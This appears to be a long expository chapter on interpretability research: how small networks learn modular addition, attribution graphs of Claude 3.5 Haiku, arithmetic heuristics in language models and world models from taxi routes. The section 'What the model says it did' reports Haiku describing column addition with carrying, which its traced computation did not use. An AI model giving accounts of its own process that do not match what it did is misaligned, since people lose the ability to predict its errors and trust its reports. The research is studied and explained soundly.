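The network soon got all its training sums right but did badly on the others, as Anna would. For thousands of passes through the data, or epochs, its answers hardly changed. Then, after about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed shift from memorising to generalising "grokking", after Robert Heinlein's word for a deep, alien understanding. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022. According to Beckmann and Queloz, one of the researchers discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) explains that some people suspected it was peculiar to transformers, until others found it in different kinds of network.

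Nanda and colleagues' networks shifted from stored answers to a general procedure only when training favoured simple solutions. The researchers used weight decay, a penalty that grows with the squares of the network's weights. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than computing them all with one procedure, so once a network gets its training sums right, the penalty favours the procedure. With less weight decay, the shift took much longer, and without weight decay or a similar pressure, it never happened. When the researchers provided enough training sums, the network improved on training sums and new sums together.

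### Turning numbers into angles

You can picture what the network learned using seven points equally spaced round a circle and numbered from 0 to 6. To add 5 and 4, you start at 0, turn five sevenths of the way round, then turn another four sevenths. You pass the start once and stop at 2. A full turn brings you back to the same place, so you don't need to divide by 7 and find the remainder.

The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on the circle. It does this on several circles at once. If n is the modulus, the angle of the number a is wa, where w = 2πf/n and 2π is a full turn. The frequency f is a whole number that sets the step size. When n is 7 and f is 2, for example, each step from one number to the next is two sevenths of a turn.

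The next task is to find the position of the total from the positions of a and b. Two standard identities from trigonometry do this:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

With n = 7 and f = 1, the number 5 is at (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 is at (−0.90, −0.43). The identities give (−0.22, 0.97), which is the position of 2.

Finally, the network compares this position with that of every possible answer c, using a third identity:

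cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 if it is wrong. The network adds up the results from its different circles, so the score of each answer is roughly

score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n),

where the sum runs over the frequencies it uses. It gives the answer with the highest score. The table shows the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7 with frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

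| Answer c | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.0** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The wrong answers all tie because, for each one, the cosines for f = 0 to 6 belong to seven points spread evenly round a circle and so add up to zero. The cosine for f = 0 is 1, and those for 4, 5 and 6 repeat those for 3, 2 and 1. So 1 + 2 × score = 0, and the score is −0.5.

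If the network computed everything exactly, one circle would be enough to pick out the right answer, but only by a small margin. With a modulus of 113 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and the answers next to it score 0.998. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five of the 56 different frequencies for this modulus: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it weighted them equally, the right answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

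### Evidence for the circles

Nanda and colleagues first analysed the network's weights with a Fourier transform, which splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. The weights that convert each number into activations contained only six frequencies of any size, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five of these. There is no reason to expect this pattern in a network that had memorised a list of answers. Of the 512 units in the network's main processing layer, 433 closely followed a single frequency. The score formula, with a suitable weight for each of the five frequencies, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores.

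A regular pattern in the weights might play no part in producing the answers, so the researchers tested whether this one did. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores greatly increased the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, but removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was mostly noise. When they instead removed the cosines and sines for the five frequencies from the activations of the processing layer, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same score.

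The third kind of evidence concerns training. After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues tested how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. They measured the loss on new sums when the network could use only those frequencies, and the loss on training sums when it could use everything except them. If a network has memorised its training sums, removing the five frequencies should make little difference.

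Removing the five frequencies made little difference for the first 1,400 epochs. Over the next 8,000, it did more and more damage, while the network's ordinary loss stayed flat on both old and new sums. The network was coming to depend on the circles before its answers showed it. Accuracy on new sums jumped in the last stage of this gradual change, between about 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers.

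These measures would not have helped anyone predict the jump because, as Barez and colleagues point out, researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues also say they could not predict when the jump would come. Vikrant Varma and colleagues had more success in predicting when networks generalise. They explained grokking as a competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises, in which weight decay favours the more efficient circuit. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the number of training sums grows, but the generalising circuit does not. They therefore predicted that a network that had learned to generalise would go back to memorising if training continued on too few examples, and experiments confirmed this.

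### The clock and the pizza

The identities for cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) require the network to multiply a coordinate of a by a coordinate of b. In a transformer, attention can do something like this, because it calculates how much of each input to pass on and multiplies the input by that amount. To see what would happen without this multiplication, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one network with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to pass on both numbers equally. Both learned to add modulo 59 perfectly.

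Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two networks used different procedures. They called the one with the multiplications the clock. The network with fixed attention seemed instead to add the two positions together, or equivalently to find the point halfway between them. The coordinates of this midpoint are

(cos(wa) + cos(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2)

(sin(wa) + sin(wb))/2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2).

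The first factor, which is the same in both lines, depends only on a − b and sets how far the midpoint is from the centre of the circle. The second factor in each line gives a direction that depends only on a + b, so pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre. These lines through the centre divide the disc into thin slices, which is why the researchers called this procedure the pizza.

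The direction is half the angle of the total, so the network still has to double it. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for any angle t. The score from one circle is then roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The clock's score is the pizza's score without the first factor. This factor does not depend on c, so on a single circle both procedures rank the possible answers in the same order unless the factor is zero. But the pizza's scores are closer to zero for some pairs than for others. For example, 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all make 2 modulo 7. With f = 1, the clock gives the right answer a score of 1 each time, while the pizza gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.22. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the centre, so the pizza gives both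 pairs the same scores on that circle, although their totals are different.

The formulas therefore suggest checking whether the score of the right answer changes with a − b. This test uses more than the network's answers, much as Sternberg used response times to learn how people scanned a list. But the effect may not show in the network's total score, because a pair of numbers that gives a low score on one circle may give a high score on another. For example, if a pizza network used frequencies 1, 2 and 3 to add modulo 7, the right answer would score 1.75 for every pair of unequal numbers.

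Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving each network only one of its circles. The network with fixed attention got 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. This network got 91% of sums right with its three main circles and 100% with all six. For the network with ordinary attention, accuracy on one circle did not depend on a − b, as expected of a clock. With three circles, it got every sum right.

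They also measured how the scores changed when each number's position moved slightly. If a network adds the two positions first, moving either one by the same small amount should have the same effect. If it multiplies them, the effect of moving one position generally depends on the other. On a scale where 100% means identical effects, the network with fixed attention scored 99% and the one with ordinary attention scored 33%.

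When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between these extremes, they found a fairly sharp change from pizza to clock, and some networks that seemed to mix the two. But many networks used neither procedure. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and the researchers left most of those procedures unexplained. So they could not tell from a network's perfect answers to all 3,481 possible sums which procedure it had learned, or even whether it used circles.

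### A more general procedure

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of a more general procedure. It relates this procedure to the Chinese remainder theorem, which is about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose we want a number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first condition allows 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Because 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common factor greater than 1, each pair of remainders identifies exactly one number in this range. So you can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results.

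This exact method can't be used for 59 or 113, which are prime. McCracken and colleagues suggest that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency favours numbers that are close together on its circle instead of allowing only those with a certain remainder. In the table for 5 + 4, the answers with positive scores at f = 1 are 1, 2 and 3. At f = 2 they are 2, 5 and 6, and at f = 3 they are 0, 2 and 4. Only 2 has a positive score at all three frequencies.

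The comparison also helps explain why a network needs so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number needed for the right answer to win by a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four frequencies chosen at random for a modulus of 113 give at least an even chance that the right answer will beat every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus ten times larger, six are enough. In the networks they trained, the number of frequencies also grew roughly logarithmically.

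They checked the account on networks with one to four layers and many training settings. In the first layer, nearly every unit's input closely matched the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b. Replacing the units with such simple waves usually left accuracy at 100%, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, the networks preferred frequencies that gave exact groups of remainders. This preference is good evidence for the comparison, because it would be hard to explain if the theorem were only a convenient way of describing the results.

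Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues used "algorithm" for what the network does on one circle, while McCracken and colleagues use it for what the whole network does. They appeal to Marr's levels of explanation to show how people could disagree about the mechanism while describing the same overall strategy. That is reasonable, but a broader description is also easier for a network to fit. It leaves open whether a particular network multiplies coordinates or adds positions, which is the difference between the clock and the pizza.

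### The original networks again

Several of the same researchers addressed that question directly in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, December 2025). They downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the units by frequency, and plotted the inputs to each group for all 3,481 sums. The points should lie on a circle if the network had already combined the angles, as the clock requires, but fill a disc if it had added the positions, because the midpoint of two points on a circle can be anywhere from the edge to the centre.

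The points filled a disc in both networks. Two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in each, and the plots were almost identical. In both, the units responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which Zhong and colleagues had taken as a sign of the pizza algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues then trained 703 networks of each of four designs. The designs with fixed and ordinary attention again gave very similar results. A simpler design that received the two positions without adding them gave a different shape, the surface of a doughnut, so the method can detect a difference. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

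The two designs still differ in some ways. With ordinary attention, a few units respond to the total a + b as well as to the two numbers separately. Zhong and colleagues' two measures also give different average results for the two designs, although neither measure always distinguishes them. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues think the measures partly reflect how well a network's frequencies make up for one another's weak spots. The example modulo 7 shows how that could happen, since a pizza with the right three frequencies gives the same total score for every pair of unequal numbers.

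This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhong and colleagues' clock network was equally accurate at every value of a − b even when it had only one circle, with no others to make up for its weak spots. A network that relied only on midpoints should have failed on opposite pairs. Perhaps the few units that respond to the total prevent this failure, and switching them off would be a good way to test that. The evidence so far suggests that both designs begin by adding positions and that ordinary attention modifies the result, but it is unclear by how much.

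Much of what Nanda and colleagues described has survived. Later studies also found that the networks they analysed place numbers on circles with several frequencies, and that the best answer is the one that scores well across the circles. But the account of how the networks combine the two numbers has changed. Removing frequencies could not have settled this, because the clock and the pizza use the same frequencies and both end with a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)). The experiments showed that the circles matter but did not confirm the multiplications, though it was easy to assume they had.

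### Does the network understand addition?

Freeborn repeated the experiment with a two-layer transformer and 60% of the sums modulo 113, and saw the same delayed shift. He considers it a clear case of a system moving from memorisation to understanding, because the circles are far more compact than a list of sums and work for new sums. Beckmann and Queloz also treat the network as an example of principled understanding, since one circuit replaces thousands of memorised sums. They report that larger language models also use several frequencies for ordinary addition.

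Neither judgement depends on how the dispute about the clock ends. A midpoint preserves the relation between two numbers and their total just as a rotation does, except when the two points are opposite each other, and other circles can cover those pairs. The network would also pass a version of Grimm's what-if test. If a increases by 10, the point for the total moves ten steps round each circle, and the answer shifts by 10. A person who understood modular addition this way would deserve credit for it, even if they had never learned to carry.

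But the network has learned much less about addition than Tom knows. Beckmann and Queloz note that its understanding is fixed once training ends, so it cannot work out a new principle when the problem changes. If we changed the modulus from 113 to 114, Tom could divide by the new number and keep the remainder, but the network would need more training.

The network also learns nothing about quantity. Suppose we relabelled every number modulo 7 by tripling it, so that 5 became 1, 4 became 5 and 2 became 6. The true sum 5 + 4 = 2 would become 1 + 5 = 6, which is also true, and every other sum would stay true as well. The relabelled addition table is therefore the same as the original, and this also holds modulo 113. So a network trained only on arbitrary symbols and their sums can't learn which symbol means one, or that 5 is more than 4. It can understand how the entries in the table depend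 on one another, which is a real part of modular addition, without learning that numbers can count things.

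## A language model that adds one way and explains another

Unlike the networks that learned modular addition, a large language model uses the same parts for many different tasks. Its features are spread across many units, so researchers can learn little about what the model is representing from the activation of a single unit. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for dealing with this problem. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

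### Building an attribution graph

The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features in a network raised or lowered which others as the network produced one answer. The researchers first train a substitute for the model's ordinary units, which process the information at each word. They leave attention, which moves information between words, unchanged. The substitute is trained to reproduce the units' output, with a penalty for having many features active at once. The largest substitute for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on average for each word or piece of a word. With so few active, people can often tell what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it.

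The researchers then give the model a single prompt and hold its attention fixed at the values it takes for that prompt. This makes the direct effect of one feature on another a simple product. If feature s has activation a and its connection to feature t has weight w, then

effect of s on t = a × w.

The input to feature t is the sum of all such effects, so the researchers can say exactly how much each earlier feature contributed to it.

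The substitute's outputs differ from the real ones, by about 22% for Haiku on the researchers' measure. The researchers therefore add error terms to the graph to make up the difference at each point. With these corrections, the substitute gives exactly the same answer as the original model on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the error terms or trace what caused them.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so the researchers prune it, keeping the features and connections that most influence the answer. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about a fifth. The researchers then manually group features that have similar roles.

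The graph describes the substitute, which might reach the same answer in a different way from the original model. To check, the researchers suppress a group of features in the original model and see whether its answer changes as the graph predicts.

### Tracing 36 + 59

When Haiku adds 36 and 59, some features respond to the approximate size of each number and others to its last digit. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activate one for a total near 92. Meanwhile, features for a last digit of 6 and a last digit of 9 activate one that works like an entry in a lookup table, and this activates a feature for totals ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95. (Ameisen and colleagues also found a path of intermediate precision, so a division into two paths is a simplification.)

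The model never has to carry. Tom would get 15 from the last digits and carry the 1, but the model's estimate of the whole total already includes the carried 1. The estimate can be rough. As long as it is less than 5 away from the true total, the closest number with the correct last digit is the right answer.

The table entries are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the result is high enough. Suppose a feature for sums of 5 received input directly from the two numbers and was active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same numbers in the same positions, so they would give the feature the same combined input. It would therefore have to be active for at least one of them, although neither makes 5. Features for particular combinations, such as 6 with 9, provide the intermediate step the model needs.

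Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph by reversing the sign of some activations. Reversing the features for the last digit of either number made the last-digit path collapse but left the estimate of the total mostly intact. Reversing the features for approximate size had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the paths are separate, for the same reason that a double dissociation was good evidence about abacus users. The answers are harder to interpret. Suppressing the 6 made the model answer 98, as if it were adding two numbers ending in 9. By the same logic, suppressing the 9 should have given a number ending in 2, but the model answered 91.

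The feature for 6 with 9 is also active outside arithmetic exercises. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 with 9, the model predicted 1998. A list of memorised exercises would not have transferred to journal citations.

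### What the model says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word, then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. But the graph for its one-word answer contained the same features as before.

The researchers explain that the model learned to add and to describe adding in different ways. Its training texts contain many accounts of column addition, and it learned to produce similar ones. Training also adjusted its weights to make 95 more likely after 36 + 59, but did not require a particular internal procedure or a description that matched it. The model could therefore have described column addition without examining its own process, much as the shoppers gave a plausible reason for choosing a pair of stockings.

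Haiku's explanation of why 36 and 59 make 95 is still a good one, and would probably satisfy Hills, who expects someone who understands a fact to be able to explain it. Its only fault is that it doesn't describe how the model reached the answer. An explanation that does is called faithful.

The difference matters for predicting mistakes. Tom's total is 10 too low when he forgets to carry. Haiku's answer could be 10 too high, even in a sum with nothing to carry, if its estimate were too far off. Someone who believed its explanation would have no reason to expect that error. For example, if Haiku estimated 32 + 54 as 92, the nearest number ending in 6 would be 96 instead of 86.

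Queloz and Beckmann cite Haiku's reply as an example of how separate circuits may produce a model's explanation and its answer, so both can be right without being connected.

### Heuristics, helices and 28 neurons

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues describe arithmetic in language models quite differently. They studied the four basic operations in four models (GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two versions of Llama 3) and concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised list. When Llama 3 worked out 226 − 68, for example, one neuron (an ordinary unit of the model) responded because the answer was between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the score of every number in that range. Many such neurons together made 158 the most likely answer.

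The researchers found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, roughly 1.5% of that layer's neurons, were enough for most of the model's performance. They could match 91% of these to a simple pattern, such as an even first number or a total within some range. Switching off all the neurons for one pattern reduced accuracy more on problems that fitted the pattern than on others. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 points from about 95%, and presumably didn't fall further because other heuristics still favoured the right answer. When the model got a problem wrong, it still had plenty of relevant heuristics, but they gave the right answer less support.

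Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, and found something closer to the circles in the small networks. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, which goes round as it rises, like a spiral staircase. The number a has a height proportional to a, and a position on each of four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

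T is the period, the number of steps that make a full turn. A circle of period 10 tracks the last digit, and one of period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. There are nine quantities in all. To test whether the models use them, the researchers gave a model an addition problem and replaced its activations for the first number with those the helix predicts for a different number. This shifted the model towards the new total almost as effectively as inserting the real activations for that different number.

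In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 mainly build a helix for the total, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock procedure, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. Clocks have been hard to tell from pizzas in much smaller networks, so Kantamneni and Tegmark have not shown enough to justify the name. They accept that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use together.

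*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months as points on a circle and could move eight steps around it instead.

It finds the total with circles of period 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year. The table shows how some of these circles identify 14 among the numbers from 1 to 24, a range that covers every total for questions up to twelve months ahead.

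| Period | Numbers at the same point as 14 | Angle between 14 and 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All even numbers | 180° |
| 5 | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 | 72° |
| 10 | 4, 14, 24 | 36° |
| 20 | 14 | 18° |

The circle of period 20 is enough to identify 14, but 13 and 15 are so close to it that a small error could lead to the wrong month. On the circle of period 2, 13 and 15 are on the opposite side from 14. When Feucht and colleagues switched off two neurons that distinguish odd from even, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring answer.

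Those two neurons belong to a set of 28 in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. The 28 form one group for each period, and each group's outputs add up to an arrow pointing to the total's position on that period's circle. By the researchers' cut-off, 16 of the 28 are involved for months and 15 for weekdays. Switching off all 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off the rest of the layer's neurons lowered it only to 86%.

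The best evidence that the model treats months as numbers comes from moving activations between questions. Feucht and colleagues ran a question such as "what month is six months after August?", took the part of the activations that carries the result, and inserted it into an ordinary sum. The model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When the answer to the month question was March, the model gave 3 or 15, depending on whether the total had gone past December. Inserting activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer February.

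These experiments also showed that the model could add correctly and still give the wrong answer. It could not say what month comes twenty months after October, but it had often found the right total, 30, and failed to convert it to June. For the month questions it got wrong, inserting its activations into a sum produced the correct total 63% of the time. Feucht and colleagues did not investigate how the conversion works.

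### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies cover different models, but that can't explain all the differences, because Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark both studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Their two accounts largely describe the same thing at different levels. For example, a neuron that responds whenever the total is 4, 9, 14, 19 and so on is a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' account, because it narrows down the answer without settling it. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account, the same neuron responds to one position on the circle of period 5.

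Haiku's division between size and last digit also fits both accounts. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* had already reported a similar division in other models, where some layers mainly estimate the size of the answer and others work out properties such as whether it is even. Ameisen and colleagues regard Haiku's features as rough and precise versions of the calculations on circles. But they also found features for totals that begin with 9. Circles do not describe these features well, so the helix is probably not the full account.

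Researchers still disagree about whether all this amounts to an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues say it doesn't, partly because the models make mistakes that a proper algorithm would not. In Kantamneni and Tegmark's tests, GPT-J correctly added only 80.5% of pairs of numbers below 100. Those errors rule out a perfectly executed algorithm, but a good procedure that runs on imprecise numbers would also make mistakes. The groups of neurons that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B are more orderly than the word "bag" suggests.

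Their figure of 28 neurons is also consistent with the 200 per layer that Nikankin and colleagues needed, because the 28 find the total, while the larger count covers all the later layers, which also have to turn the total into an answer. All these models read a number such as 59 as a single symbol. Models that read it digit by digit would have to use a different method, which might be closer to Tom's.

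### A diagnosis the prompt does not mention

Medicine is harder to test than addition because nobody can try every case, as they can with the 10,000 sums. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which one other symptom to ask about. Haiku's most likely answer was visual disturbances, followed by protein in the urine.

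Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. In the graph, an important path from the patient's symptoms to the answer ran through a group of features for preeclampsia, activated mainly by the pregnancy and to a lesser extent by the blood pressure. If the model had suggested these signs merely because the words often appear near "pregnant" and "blood pressure", the graph should have run straight from the symptom features to the answer. Features for a rival diagnosis, disorders of the gallbladder and bile ducts, were also active.

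When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the features for its other symptoms became inactive, and the model's most likely question changed to whether the patient had lost her appetite, a common symptom of the rival diagnosis. This change is more informative than a loss of accuracy would have been, because it makes sense if the model had been choosing its question to suit a diagnosis.

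This was a textbook case, and others were less clear-cut. For a man with tiredness, breathlessness and swollen ankles, Haiku produced a question about chest pain. The question was sensible but depended partly on features for acute coronary syndrome (a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart) that received only weak input from the symptoms in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model seems to use many heuristics at once, some more medically sound than others.

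### Whether heuristics rule out understanding

A model that estimates 36 + 59 as "about 92" may still answer reliably and understand addition, because another mechanism may supply what the estimate lacks. The estimate alone would be unreliable, and the last digit alone would leave 5, 15, 25 and so on as possible answers, but together they give 95. Queloz and Beckmann call it the heuristic exclusion fallacy to conclude from the estimate that the model does not understand addition. The same inference is more reasonable with a pupil who adds whenever a word problem contains "more", since he probably has nothing else to rely on.

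They propose a definition for such systems, under which a model understands what it is doing in a particular case when "its output issues from sound circuitry for the task at hand". Circuitry is sound to the extent that its parts correspond to the parts of the subject that matter for the task, in a way that would give correct answers over a stated range of cases. The model must also activate the circuitry in that case and apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the answer. Sound circuitry can consist of several mechanisms that are inadequate alone, and the model may use different circuitry for different cases.

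Queloz and Beckmann distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which depends on how accurate and general its circuitry is, from its hold, which is how reliably that circuitry determines the answer. A model can have a good procedure but often answer using a worse one. In work they describe, researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements often outweigh it. Rai and colleagues (2025) found a similar problem in models that had to balance brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms could raise accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. Similarly, Llama got the correct total of 30 for twenty months after October, but that total did not determine its answer.

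On this definition, Haiku arguably understands two-digit addition. The last digit of a sum does depend only on the last digits of the numbers, and its approximate size on their approximate sizes. But Ben's cue doesn't correspond to anything in arithmetic.

One objection is that researchers have to interpret the features before they can say whether the features correspond to anything, and this is difficult even in arithmetic. Ameisen and colleagues admit that when they looked only at the texts that activated one feature, they thought it was for totals ending in 5, when it was actually for adding 6 and 9. They could correct such mistakes by checking every sum of two numbers below 100, but nobody can check every patient with a headache. Queloz and Beckmann rightly require independent grounds for the interpretation, but these are often hard to find.

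Another objection is that human minds also contain many mechanisms of uneven quality, so machines do not need a special concept. Queloz and Beckmann agree that human minds are like this. People who are confident that they understand a familiar device often find, when they try to explain it, that they know only fragments. But Queloz and Beckmann reply that people's abilities to do, explain and correct something usually go together, partly because people use pen and paper, and each other, to reconcile the fragments. This is true often enough to be useful to a teacher, but not always, as Benny's two answers to the same sum show.

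The most serious objection is that this method can explain only a little of what a large model does. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and say that even those capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Without the error terms, the best substitute for a smaller model had the same most likely next word as that model on only half of a set of moderately difficult prompts. When Ameisen and colleagues altered a feature, the substitute predicted the effects reasonably well one layer later but much less well after many layers.

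The method holds attention fixed, so it also misses whatever attention contributes to the reasoning. For example, when Haiku was asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, it chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that it answered B because features marked B as the correct option, but did not show how it knew that 1945 was right, which is usually the part that matters to a doctor or a teacher.

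Newer models make the problem harder. Haiku and the Llama model that Feucht and colleagues studied in 2026 both date from 2024 and are far less capable than today's leading models. Queloz and Beckmann reply that small models prove that sound circuitry is possible, and that larger models tend to generalise better. They also say that assessing a model on one kind of task doesn't require explaining the whole model. They are right about that, but proving that sound circuitry is possible doesn't show that a particular model used it for a particular patient. When no trace of that answer is available, they recommend giving the model new and difficult cases, and checking that its answers change when relevant details change but not when irrelevant ones do.

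## Whether a model of taxi routes contains a street map

If nobody can trace how a model reached an answer, testers can still give it new and difficult cases, but a failure may have more than one explanation. A taxi driver who tries to turn into a street that doesn't exist may have a wrong idea of the city, or he may know the city well but be mistaken about where he is. Two groups of researchers have studied the errors of one model, and each has given a different one of these explanations.

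Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was a list of symbols for the origin, the destination, the turns (such as N, E and SW) and the end. The models learned to predict the next symbol and never saw a map. The researchers started from records of real taxi rides but constructed the routes themselves. One model learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest under varying traffic, and a third from random walks, which often pass the destination before stopping.

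All three did well on ordinary tests. For new pairs of origins and destinations, 97% of the first model's routes were the shortest possible. Each model's most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for a random direction. A probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the activations with 91 to 99% accuracy.

### Testing for a map

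A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore devised two tests of which continuations a model allows after a whole route. Suppose a taxi can reach corner A by going north then east, or east then north. The streets from A are the same either way, so a model with a correct map should allow the same continuations after both routes. Now suppose drivers can go north or west from both A and another corner, B. The next turn alone is not enough to distinguish A from B. But if drivers can turn east one block north of A but not one block north of B, then "north, east"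 is possible only from A. A model with a correct map should allow that continuation after routes to A and reject it after routes to B.

The researchers counted a continuation as allowed if the model gave every turn in it a probability above 1%. The table shows how often each model allowed the same continuations from the same place. For pairs of different places, it shows what share of the model's implied differences were real and what share of the real differences the model picked up.

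| Training routes | Same place, same continuations | Implied differences that were real | Real differences picked up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% |
| Shortest in varying traffic | 5% | 37% | 24% |
| Random walks | 50% | 99% | 100% |

The random-walk model could tell places apart almost perfectly, but it failed half of the same-place tests, which are strict. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations after one route and checked them after the other. The pair failed if the model gave even one turn a probability below 1%. If the continuations were 80 turns long, the model had to pass 2,400 checks per pair. It would fail half the pairs even if each check had only a 1 in 3,500 independent chance of failing.

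Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They had the model produce 6,400 routes between randomly chosen places. Whenever a route contained an impossible turn, their program added a nearby street that would let the route continue for as long as possible. The resulting map had streets that were labelled northwest but headed east, and others that would need flyovers to cross the streets below.

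Finally, they forced the models off their routes by replacing some turns with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability. Replacing 1% of turns lowered the shortest-route model's share of valid routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% lowered it to 6%. Many more of the random-walk model's routes stayed valid, but replacing 75% of its turns lowered the share to 51%. They concluded that the models were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

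### The map in the activations

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked for a map inside the random-walk model. To get a characteristic pattern for each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many visits to it and subtracted the average for all intersections. On new routes, the pattern that best matched the model's activations was that of the taxi's true intersection 99.7% of the time.

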